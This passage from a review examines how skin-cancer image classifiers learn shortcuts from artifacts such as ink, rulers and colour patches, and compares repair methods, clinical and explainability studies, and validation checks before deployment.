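Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, painted artificial skin over every colour patch in their training images and trained a new network of the same kind. The table compares this network with the original on the tests that added or removed patches to show how strongly the original relied on them.

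| Test images | Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| All | Specificity | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Benign, patch painted over | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Retraining raised the number of cancers recognised beside a patch from about 69 to about 185 of 361, but this improvement is not visible in the ordinary test. The results of that test, in the first two rows, hardly differ between the two networks, and the networks' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.96.

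The repair worked almost completely for benign lesions, where painting over a patch now changed only 0.6% of the classifications. But adding a patch still made the retrained network miss about four in ten of the cancers it had recognised without one. Its training images contained no patches, just as Pewton and colleagues trained a network on images without dark corners. A natural next experiment would be to paste patches beside malignant lesions in the training images, so that patches appear with both diagnoses.

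Inpainting may also have introduced a new cue. All the painted-over patches were in benign images, so a network could learn that artificial skin means a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this, but their figures don't rule it out. When they painted over random areas in images without patches, the original network's sensitivity fell by 3.2 points and the retrained network's by 7.5. Some of these areas overlapped the lesion, which would affect both networks, but the larger drop would be expected if the retrained network had learned to associate artificial skin with benign lesions. For this case, they propose painting over random areas of both benign and malignant training images, which should prevent the problem.

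Newer models are no easier to fix this way. In *S²COPE*, adding a patch to malignant images made the model classify 74.9% of them as benign. Filtering guided by visual concepts only reduced this to 59.9%.

### Penalising attention to the wrong place

Developers can also leave the images alone and change the loss. If someone has marked the irrelevant part of each training image, such as the patch, the loss can include a penalty whenever the score responds to that part. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, trace the idea to a 2017 method called "right for the right reasons". Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, its loss is

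L = L_diagnosis + λ · ‖ M ⊙ ∇ₓf(x) ‖²

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the input gradient, the same quantity shown in the simplest saliency map. The mask M is 1 for every irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the mask and gradient pixel by pixel, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The model is then trained to diagnose correctly while keeping the saliency map dark over the patch.

Rieger and colleagues applied this approach to colour patches in 2020, but calculated each region's influence differently. According to Nauta and colleagues, Rieger's group reported a modest gain in performance on the ordinary ISIC test.

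The penalty has the same faults as the map. In the toy classifier described earlier, the darkest ink (k = 1) adds 0.5 to the score but has a gradient of zero, so the penalty would also be zero. In real networks, a change to the image too small to see can alter the gradient drastically, so training may reduce the gradient at one exact image and leave it large at nearly identical ones.

Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find near the image:

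L = L_diagnosis + λ · max ‖ M ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + M ⊙ ξ) ‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

The changes affect only the marked pixels. In the toy example, with ε = 0.2, training would also cover ink of darkness 0.8, where the gradient is 0.2, and penalise that gradient. Finding the true maximum is not feasible for a large network, so three approximations were tried. One takes the worst of several random changes, another searches for a bad change step by step, and the third calculates a limit that no change can exceed.

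They compared these methods on ISIC images by dividing the images into groups and reporting each network's accuracy in its worst group. A network that relies on a shortcut typically does badly in the group where the shortcut fails.

| Training method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Original gradient penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% |
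| Best earlier method tested | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| New penalty, random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| New penalty, step-by-step search | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| New penalty, upper limit | 85.4% | 71.5% |

The best version raised accuracy in the worst group by 26.5 points without lowering the average, which is one of the more encouraging results for skin images. However, the three versions differ a good deal, and results for the last one varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 9.2 points). The groups also contain different lesions, so part of the gain could come from the network getting better at difficult lesions rather than relying less on the patch. Testing it on the same images with and without an added patch would show how much of that reliance is gone.

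### Training against an artifact detector

Adversarial unlearning works on the network's internal features. The developer splits the network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers (the features), and a small final part, or head, which turns those numbers into a diagnosis. The developer then trains a second head to detect an artifact, such as ink, from the same numbers. If it succeeds, the features must contain information about that artifact.

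Training improves the artifact head in the usual way, but reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the extractor. With θ for the extractor's weights and η for the step size, each update is

θ ← θ − η · ( ∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − μ · ∂L_artifact/∂θ )

The first term adjusts the weights to improve diagnosis, the second adjusts them so that the artifact head cannot detect ink from the features, and μ sets the balance between the two. If training succeeds, the features contain no information about ink, so the diagnosis head cannot use it as a shortcut.

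A variant trains the extractor to keep the artifact head undecided. If p is the probability of ink that this head gives, the extractor minimises

L_confusion = −½ · [ log p + log(1 − p) ]

which is lowest at p = 0.5. This avoids an odd failure of plain reversal, in which the head ends up wrong every time. A detector that is always wrong contains as much information as one that is always right.

Bissoto and colleagues used gradient reversal with seven artifact heads at once, one for each artifact they had labelled. The comparison below uses the same ResNet18 throughout.

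| Repair | Trap test, AUC | Atlas dermoscopy, AUC | Atlas ordinary photographs, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Average background | 62.4% | 70.5% | Not tested |
| Seven artifact heads | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

They concluded that debiasing methods were "not ready" for skin-lesion models, mainly because the repaired network did barely better than guessing on the trap test. They also tried a larger training set of 25,331 images, more complex artifact heads, and splitting a deeper network at a different place, but none of these helped. The repaired network did do somewhat better than the original on images from the Atlas.

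The trap set may be unusually hard for this method. If nearly all the training melanomas have rulers beside them, any feature that helps recognise melanoma also helps predict a ruler. Reversing the ruler head's gradient pushes the extractor to discard some of the features needed for the diagnosis.

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that when seven heads work together, nobody can tell which help and which harm, so they tested one artifact at a time. From 35,574 ISIC images, they removed the ink-marked benign lesions and added about 20 altered copies of each ink-marked malignant image, so that the network would learn a strong link between ink and malignancy. They did the same for rulers. They then tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions, using the original ink-marked photographs for the ink test and adding rulers digitally for the ruler test. The table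 gives the average AUC over six training runs.

| Method and test images | Ink | Rulers |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, images without the artifact | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| No repair, images with the artifact | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Reversed gradient, images with the artifact | 95.7% | 87.4% |
| Confusion, images with the artifact | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Both, images with the artifact | 94.9% | 95.8% |

The best method for ink recovered about five-eighths of the AUC lost to the artifact, and the best method for rulers recovered about three-quarters. Neither noticeably harmed performance on images without the artifact. But the best method for ink was the worst for rulers. A developer could not have known this in advance and would need pairs of images with and without each artifact to choose a method.

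These AUCs may also overstate how well the repair worked. In the original Heidelberg experiment, ink lowered the marketed device's specificity far more than its AUC, so a repaired network with an AUC of 95.7% could still produce many false alarms on inked moles. Counting false alarms at a fixed threshold would show whether it does.

The later results support a less pessimistic conclusion than the one from 2020. Researchers can remove a large part of an artifact's effect when they know the artifact, have labelled it in the training images and deal with it alone. This holds for ink, rulers and patches, and for three quite different kinds of repair. However, none of these experiments removed the effect entirely, and most dealt with a single artifact in a setting where it was the main problem. Bissoto and colleagues had the harder goal of a network that resists seven artifacts together, and none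 of the later experiments repeats their trap test.

### Editing a finished network

Retraining takes time and requires the training images, which a hospital or regulator will not have. Some methods change the finished network without retraining it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* by Pahde and colleagues describes several of them as part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding a spurious cue, modeling how the network represents it, repairing the network and testing it again.

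The model of the cue is a direction in the outputs of one layer. If a is the list of a layer's outputs for an image, and h is a direction of length 1 that separates images with rulers from images without them, then h · a measures how much "ruler" the layer has registered. The simplest edit subtracts that amount every time the network runs:

a′ = a − (h · a) h

This method needs no training and no outline of the ruler. It also works for cues that a mask cannot mark, such as a colour shift, which has no fixed place in the image.

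Removing a cue can also remove useful information, which Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". Suppose the direction for blue-violet ink overlaps with the direction for a blue-white veil, a real sign of melanoma, and the dot product of the two unit vectors is 0.6. Subtracting the ink then also removes 0.6², or 36%, of the network's signal for the veil. A later version of the method makes the edit only when the layer's activations seem to contain the artifact, which leaves other images unchanged. The network would still lose part of the veil signal in images of inked lesions, which matters because doctors tend to ink the lesions that worry them.

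Pahde and colleagues report that these repairs, and others that need some further training, made three kinds of network more robust on medical data that included ISIC images. They used both real artifacts, such as rulers and plasters, and a black circle they added to melanoma images.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification* (2026) also aims to correct a trained classifier, one that did much better on ISIC images with patches than on those without. Closing that gap would be a poor goal for the correction, because even a network that ignored patches completely would probably show a large gap. The output of Nauta and colleagues' retrained network hardly changed when they painted over the patches in benign images, yet the network correctly classified 99.3% of those lesions as benign and only 58.6% of the benign lesions photographed without a patch.

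### Does somebody have to name the cue first?

Most of these repairs need a label for the artifact in each training image, and some need its outline. *Skin Deep Unlearning* labelled ink and rulers by hand, with colour-detecting software to help with the ink, and notes that people without medical training can do this quickly. Ghitu and colleagues report that their penalty can work with outlines for only a fifth of the training images. The effort of labelling is therefore a smaller obstacle than not knowing which artifacts to label.

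Reveal2Revise is meant to help make models ignore such cues. To find the cues in a network trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC images, Pahde and colleagues looked for groups of images, or of internal units, that behaved differently from the rest. They found the black circle, rulers, white hair and a bluish tint, but each search method missed something. Clustering ordinary saliency maps revealed the black circle but scattered the ruler images among the others. The rulers formed a group only when the researchers clustered values from inside the network.

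Some cues did not stand out because the network used them so often that they looked normal. In tests on other kinds of medical data, this happened with an artificial timestamp and with noise added to heart recordings. This is a worry for skin images too, because colour patches appear in nearly half of the benign ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, and a cue that common could also look normal. The researchers who ran these tests found each cue they considered with at least one method, but they already knew what to look for.

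A network can sometimes be trained to ignore a cue that people cannot see, if a label approximates that cue. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei wanted their networks to ignore differences between cameras, and used the size of the original image as a rough guide to the camera. Training ResNeXt-101 against this label with the confusion method raised its AUC from 76.8% to 85.7% on photographs from a Korean hospital and from 85.3% to 90.8% on a set of dermoscopic images. The same method lowered the AUC of ResNet-101 on all five test sets, so a developer has to check the result on outside images for each new network.

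### A better map is not proof of a repair

A network trained with a penalty on its saliency map can reduce that penalty in two ways. It can stop relying on the artifact, or its gradients can shrink while the artifact still affects the score.

In their ISIC experiments, Ghitu and colleagues measured how much the gradient could vary in the marked areas compared with the rest of the image. A lower ratio should mean a greater focus on the lesion. The original gradient penalty had the lowest ratio of all the methods (0.84, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training), but also the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the repairs. Ghitu and colleagues explain that the network had become insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion.

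Dark corners are a second example, this time without any penalty on the map. For large corners, Pewton and colleagues thought the network trained with hard-edged artificial corners had the best Grad-CAM maps, with nearly all the brightness in the centre of the image. That network still flagged 87% of the benign lesions with large corners. The maps they show are single examples chosen at random, so they may not be typical, but a doctor who saw one would have had no reason to suspect the corners.

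Repairs made without saliency maps can be misjudged in the same way if someone checks them only with maps. Nauta and colleagues avoided this by adding patches to the malignant test images again after retraining. This test showed that their network, which no longer needed patches to recognise a benign lesion, still missed many cancers with a patch beside them.

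## What could this do to patients, and would a heat map help the doctor notice?

If a spurious cue raises the melanoma score, doctors may cut out a harmless mole. A pathologist will discover the mistake under the microscope, but by then the patient has a scar and has spent time worrying. If the cue lowers the score, doctors may leave a cancer in place, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the lesion has grown.

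### Needless biopsies

The harm from false alarms depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions that a clinic photographs. If p is the share of melanomas, the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas is

PPV = (sensitivity · p) / [ sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p) ]

In the Heidelberg ink experiment, 18% of the lesions were melanomas, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) was 56% without ink and 28% with it. A clinic that checks many ordinary moles would see a smaller share of melanomas. The table applies the experiment's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 lesions, 5% of them melanomas.

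| | No ink | Ink beside every lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (of 50) | 48 | 50 |
| Benign lesions flagged (of 950) | 151 | 515 |
| Share of alarms that are melanomas | 24% | 9% |

Ink adds 364 false alarms. The two additional melanomas detected come from a difference of one melanoma among the 23 in the experiment, so they are not a real benefit.

The number of needless biopsies these alarms cause depends on when the ink is applied. If doctors ink only the lesions they have already decided to remove, the alarms cause no extra biopsies. But if a nurse circles every mole that worries a patient, and the doctor then photographs the moles and consults the classifier, the right-hand column applies. With ink beside only one lesion in forty, as in the 2019 ISIC images, there would be about 9 additional false alarms per 1,000 lesions.

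If only one alarm in eleven is for a real melanoma, a busy doctor may also start to dismiss the classifier's alarms, including the correct ones.

### Missed cancers

The best evidence that an artifact can make a classifier miss cancers comes from a research model rather than a marketed device. When Nauta and colleagues pasted colour patches beside malignant lesions, their network's sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. At those rates, it would miss about 40 of 50 cancers instead of about 6.

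A benign result from such a network would offer little reassurance. The network classified 99.9% of the benign lesions that had a patch as benign. If 5% of lesions with a patch were cancers, a benign result would lower the risk of cancer only from 5% to about 4%.

This harm is most likely in a clinic that routinely places a colour chart or sticker beside lesions and uses a classifier trained on images in which patches appeared only with benign lesions. The harm would be hard to notice because the clinic would see few alarms and no obvious mistakes. To establish that a patch caused a particular miss, someone would have to run the original photograph again with the patch removed, using the same version of the software.

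### What studies in clinics have found

Prospective studies, which collect their cases as patients arrive, are the best evidence of how classifiers perform in practice. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 of them, with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of about 75%. The classifiers on their own did about as well, with 80.9% and 75.6%.

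The classifiers varied widely around these averages, with sensitivity ranging from 16.4% to 100% and specificity from 37.4% to 98.3%. The network with the lowest sensitivity flagged only 9 of 55 melanomas but almost never raised a false alarm. Either a cue that lowers scores or a threshold set too high could produce this pattern, and the published percentages are not enough to tell these causes apart.

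Most of the studies also included only lesions that already looked suspicious or were of particular types. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this to make sensitivity look too high and specificity too low compared with routine practice. In their main text, they say a classifier may do worse in a clinic because of image quality, device differences and patient selection, but they do not mention ink, rulers or hair.

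Only one of the 11 studies provided usable figures for dermatologists working with a classifier. They used Moleanalyzer pro, the product from the Heidelberg experiments. Their sensitivity was 91.9% with it and 84.2% without it, and their specificity was 83.7% with it and 72.1% without it. These results are encouraging, but the study included 38 melanomas, so the gain in sensitivity comes from two or three lesions.

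The same product did much worse in Australia. Miller and colleagues tested it on 373 lesions that doctors at two skin-cancer clinics in Queensland found suspicious enough to biopsy. It flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, whereas studies of the device in Europe and North America had found sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1%. It cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (53.7%), and its AUC was about 61% at both clinics.

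The doctors requested the score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions. If they had relied on it to choose which lesions to remove, they would have spared 139 patients an unnecessary biopsy but left 42 melanomas in place, 8 of them invasive.

Miller and colleagues did not record artifacts, so these errors should not be attributed to ink just because the specificity is close to the 45.8% that the Heidelberg group measured with ink. They suggest that the training images may not suit Australian patients, and that melanomas may differ between countries in appearance and stage. All the invasive melanomas in their study were at most 1 mm deep, and earlier studies had found that such networks do worse on thin melanomas. The benign lesions were also difficult, since experienced doctors had found them suspicious.

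Newer models may make fewer mistakes overall. McNulty (2026) describes a study with a mix of cases closer to what clinics see, in which a recent model called PanDerm correctly diagnosed 72.2% of lesions, compared with 56.7% for an older network and 74.2% for dermoscopy experts with more than ten years' experience. When the task was only to separate malignant from benign lesions, the AI correctly classified 94% to 97% of the benign ones and had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82%, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 70%. A cue such as a colour patch can do more harm when a classifier already leans towards calling lesions benign, because a small drop in the malignancy score can be enough to make it miss a cancer.

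Accuracy also doesn't show what a doctor will do with the result. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared a classifier with dermatologists in Germany, but states that it did not examine how the classifier would affect their treatment decisions. A patient may come to no harm if the doctor recognises and ignores a score distorted by ink.

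### Do explanations make doctors more accurate?

Developers often present explanations as a way for doctors to catch a classifier's mistakes. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations in skin-cancer tools. Seventeen of them used image-based explanations, and Grad-CAM was the most common method.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reported a large dermoscopy test of a more informative kind of explanation. Fourteen dermatologists marked recognised signs of melanomas and nevi on 3,611 images, and a network learned to find these signs. It diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two signs of melanoma. It listed the signs in words and outlined where it had found them. The dermatologists who advised on the design had objected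 that coloured heat maps obscured their view of the lesion.

The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first without AI, then with the network's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Average balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis alone. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

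Explanations affected the clinicians' confidence and trust much more than their accuracy. Compared with seeing only the system's diagnosis, seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Chanda and colleagues welcome this because it could encourage doctors to adopt such systems. But if confidence rises and accuracy hardly changes, doctors will also be more confident in some of their wrong diagnoses.

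A later experiment was more favourable. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

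The average gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed once. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look could help even without an explanation. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped by itself.

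*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad saliency map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and the map added less than one percentage point.

| Study | Readers | Explanation | AI result alone | With explanation |
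|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Named signs and outlined regions | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Named signs and outlined regions | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad map | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy and the third gives accuracy. All three studies found a small improvement, so explanations may help a little on average. That does not mean they help when the classifier is wrong, which is what matters here.

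### What happens when the AI is wrong?

In the 2024 study, explanations did not clearly help doctors catch the network's mistakes. Clinicians agreed with its wrong diagnoses in 63% of cases without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The increase could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. But the interval makes a large fall unlikely, and a large fall is what we would expect if explanations were a dependable safeguard.

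Clinicians who agree with a wrong diagnosis were not necessarily misled by it, because some lesions are hard for everyone and they might have made the same mistake alone. But that should affect both percentages, so it does not explain why the explanations failed to reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses.

The errors in the study were also ordinary ones rather than ones the researchers had caused with ink. Clinicians might trust a score less if they could see ink beside the mole. But if they followed ink-related false alarms at the same rates as the errors in the study, the 364 additional alarms in the earlier example would lead to about 229 needless biopsies without explanations and 247 with them. Doctors would prevent some of the harm, but most of it would remain.

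Two other results from the 2024 study suggest that clinicians did not use the explanations mainly to look for mistakes. They trusted the system's uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones (both about 7 out of 10), even though it displayed how certain it was. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had also picked out the same signs. Trusting a colleague who gives the same reasons is reasonable, but agreement on the signs is less useful as a check because the clinician and the system can share a mistake.

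The eye-tracking study found that dermatologists look more carefully when they disagree with the AI. With explanations, their eyes stopped on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. This could help them reject a false alarm caused by ink if they already think the mole is harmless. It would help less when they are unsure about the mole, because they may accept the AI's diagnosis before they look closely. When the AI was wrong, the study found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

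Studies in other areas of medicine show how much the choice of cases matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but included only cases in which the advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept the advice would look helpful in such a test, but would do harm if the advice were wrong.

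*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a stricter design, which tests whether doctors notice a bad explanation. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations for an AI's recommended insulin dose with false ones, made by shuffling the reasons and their weights, and did not tell the doctors. The equivalent for skin lesions would be to show doctors a false alarm caused by ink, with the classifier's real saliency map.

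### Can a map justify trust in a single diagnosis?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that developers should establish whether a medical AI is reliable through thorough internal and external validation rather than through explanations of its individual decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had also objected to using explanations added after a model is trained when the decisions are high-stakes. Chanda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both objections involve confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes.

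A saliency map of a skin lesion shows which part of the image influenced the network's diagnosis, but not which feature in that part. Suppose the map highlights the lower left of a lesion. A doctor will expect to find a sign of melanoma there, and may well find one, since many harmless moles have a slightly irregular border. The doctor will then assume that the network responded to the border. But if the highlighted area also contains an ink mark, the network may have responded to the ink, and the map would look the same. If the area contains nothing that a doctor would recognise as relevant, the map gives the doctor no explanation for the diagnosis.

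Chanda and colleagues accept this criticism of ordinary heat maps and agree that validation is important. They argue, however, that doctors still need a way to judge the case in front of them, and that an explanation can provide one if it names a recognised sign and shows where it is. This is an improvement because the doctor can check the claim. If ink led the network to report grey patterns in a mole, the doctor could look for them and see that only ink was there.

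But the check works only if the named signs produced the diagnosis. They did in the 2024 system, where the network derived the diagnosis from them. For the 2025 study, the researchers added a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could also train on images without marked signs. This improved accuracy, but ink could now raise the melanoma score directly while the explanation listed signs from the other output.

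The outlined regions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Chanda and colleagues trained the 2024 system to produce maps that matched the areas dermatologists marked. Its Grad-CAM signal was on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. The researchers take this as a sign that their network had learned fewer false associations, but the training would be expected to produce a high ratio whether or not ink still affected the score. A doctor who relied on the outlines to reveal ink might therefore be less likely to see a warning.

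Good average validation results can hide a rare artifact with a large effect. Ghassemi's alternative, validation, therefore works for artifacts only if it includes enough cases with artifacts and the results for those cases are reported separately.

On balance, the evidence weighs against using heat maps as a safeguard for individual patients. Doctors can already see ink, a ruler or a sticker in the photograph, but they need to know whether the classifier they are using responds to it. If it might, the doctor can wipe off the ink or move the ruler, take another photograph and check whether the score changes much more than it does between ordinary repeat shots.

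### When no doctor sees the photograph

Some systems now classify lesions as benign without a doctor's review. HealthDay (2026) reported in October on a study of 8,391 patients referred urgently for suspected skin cancer at two hospital sites. The software, a class III medical device (the highest risk class in Europe), first checked that each picture was a dermoscopic image of adequate quality, then looked for the most dangerous diagnoses before less serious ones. Patients whose lesions it classified as benign went home without a clinician reviewing the case. A dermatologist assessed the high-risk cases remotely.

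After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, between 2,100 and 2,600 people in all. Between 26% and 29% of patients in this pathway had a biopsy, compared with 43% of those who saw a doctor in person. The researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up.

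These results are promising, but they provide little evidence about spurious cues. HealthDay's summary does not mention artifacts. It also does not describe the comparison as randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the difference in biopsies. A missed melanoma may also take time to discover if the patient has gone home without a biopsy.

This arrangement protects patients much better against false alarms than against missed melanomas. If ink raises the score of a harmless mole, a dermatologist looks at the photograph and can correct the mistake. But if a colour patch lowers the score of a melanoma enough for the software to call it benign, nobody reviews the photograph, so even an accurate heat map would make no difference. The software's image check may reject blurred pictures, but a sharp photograph with a colour patch in it could pass.

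*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster written entirely by employees of the manufacturer Skin Analytics, reports that the company's device for assessing suspicious lesions had sensitivities of 94.6% to 98.1% for different groups of cancers and precancerous lesions. An earlier study of the company's product DERM, included in the meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, found that it flagged 241 of 249 melanomas. But for lesions that did not look suspicious, the reference diagnosis could come from a clinician's assessment instead of a biopsy, so a melanoma that both DERM and the clinician missed would not count as an error.

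Skin Analytics (2026) has since announced DERM Zero, which makes autonomous decisions from pictures taken with an ordinary smartphone, without a dermatoscope or a hospital appointment. The company says its technology already handles one in nine urgent skin cancer assessments in England, and that "every cancer detected is validated against histopathology". This check can reveal false alarms, but finding missed cancers requires checking lesions that the software cleared. Photographs taken at home may also show things seldom seen in clinic photographs, such as clothing, jewellery or a coin placed beside the mole for scale.

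Many consumer apps have much less evidence behind them. *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (Dermatology Times, 2026) reports that a review of apps available in Europe found 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer, and that most of the dermatology apps it examined lacked clinical validation.

In December, HealthDay (2026) reported on a test of ten such apps with photographs from 193 patients, each with one biopsied lesion. The researchers wanted an app to flag at least 90% of cancers and precancerous lesions and clear at least 80% of benign ones. Two apps met the first target, one met the second and none met both. Two apps flagged every melanoma but cleared only about 14% of the other lesions.

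At the other extreme, one app missed all 20 melanomas, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*. The senior researcher, Murad Alam, thinks the greatest danger is an app that confidently reassures someone with melanoma. He suggests that developers have little reason to improve their apps when no regulation requires it. Neither news report mentions shortcuts or whether the photographs contained ink or rulers. Trained clinic staff took the pictures, and clinics often mark lesions before a biopsy, so it would be worth checking the photographs for ink before drawing conclusions about how the apps would do at home.

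Even an app that flags lesions correctly may not lead to more cancers being found. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes a Dutch trial with nearly 20,000 people in one health insurance plan. Those with free access to an AI skin app were no more likely than the others to be diagnosed with skin cancer within a year, but they made more healthcare visits for benign lesions. An app that also reacted to stray objects in home photographs could add to those visits.

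## What should be checked before and after a system enters the clinic?

Before using a classifier, a clinic needs to know how well it works on the photographs the clinic will take, and whether ink, rulers, stickers or dark corners change its results. No single test answers both questions. A reasonable sequence of checks is:

1. Fix the software version and the threshold, then test on images from clinics that supplied no training data.
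2. Report the results separately for images with and without each artifact.
3. Add or remove one artifact at a time and compare the scores.
4. Make small changes that should not matter, such as turning the picture.
5. Control how staff take photographs, and reject unsuitable ones.
6. Keep checking after release, and repeat the paired tests whenever the software or the camera changes.

### Testing at other clinics

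Testing only on images from the training clinics often makes a classifier look better than it is, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*. The training images may not resemble the wider population, or information from them may leak into the test set.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, similarly recommends in its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that test data generally come from sites that did not contribute to development. It suggests using at least three US clinics or health systems in different regions. The FDA also asks companies to state which version they tested and how it differs from the one they release. This matters for products like Moleanalyzer pro, whose results on pictures without artifacts changed between the Heidelberg experiments.

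The draft also recommends processing test images only in ways that match real use. Otherwise, the results may not apply in the clinic. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer pro on 350 lesions, each photographed both through a dermatoscope and as an ordinary close-up. Sensitivity was 88.2% on the dermoscopic images and 60.5% on the close-ups. The researchers had cropped the close-ups to reduce skin markings and dark edges. This was sensible for comparing the two kinds of photograph, because ink could otherwise have explained part of the difference. But a clinic that doesn't crop its close-ups cannot assume it would get the same results.

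External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new clinics. The FDA warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the test data contain the same confounders as the development data.

### Separate results for each artifact

Reporting results separately for inked and uninked lesions can reveal a problem that is not visible in the averages, but most studies include too few inked lesions. The Australian study by Miller and colleagues had 373 lesions, of which 114 were melanomas. If ink were as rare as in the 2019 ISIC images, a study of that size would include about nine inked lesions, about three of them melanomas. Missing one of those three would lower the sensitivity for inked lesions by 33 percentage points.

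In its draft, the FDA recommends subgroup analyses by clinic, camera brand and other relevant confounders, which could include ink. But it does not expect a subgroup to be large enough for a statistical test unless the company makes a specific claim about it. A company could follow the recommendation and still report a result for ink based on a handful of photographs. Collecting extra photographs with artifacts would help.

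Even a large subgroup would not show that ink caused the mistakes, because doctors tend to ink suspicious moles. The breakdown helps identify which artifacts to examine with paired tests, much like the concept audits described earlier.

### How many melanomas does a paired test need?

In the Heidelberg experiment, the device flagged all 23 melanomas when they had ink beside them. The ink therefore did not cause it to miss any, but this result is less reassuring than it sounds.

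Let p be the true share of melanomas that would change from malignant to benign when someone adds ink. If the n melanomas in a test are independent, the chance that none of them changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 23 melanomas, 3/n is 13% and the exact bound is 12.2%, so the experiment rules out only rates above about one in eight.

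| Melanomas tested | Upper bound if none changes | Upper bound if one changes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% | 19.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Several photographs of the same melanoma count as one melanoma, because their classifications are likely to change together. The bound also applies only to melanomas like those in the test. If most of the test melanomas are obvious, with scores far above the threshold, few will change classification even if their scores shift.

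Developers can learn more from a small test if they record the scores as well as the classifications. Suppose a colour patch lowers every melanoma's score by 0.05, and all the melanomas in the test start above 0.6. None will fall below a threshold of 0.5, but 23 pairs would be enough to show the drop. The developer would then know that a patch could cause melanomas scoring just above 0.5 to be missed, and could count these in a larger collection.

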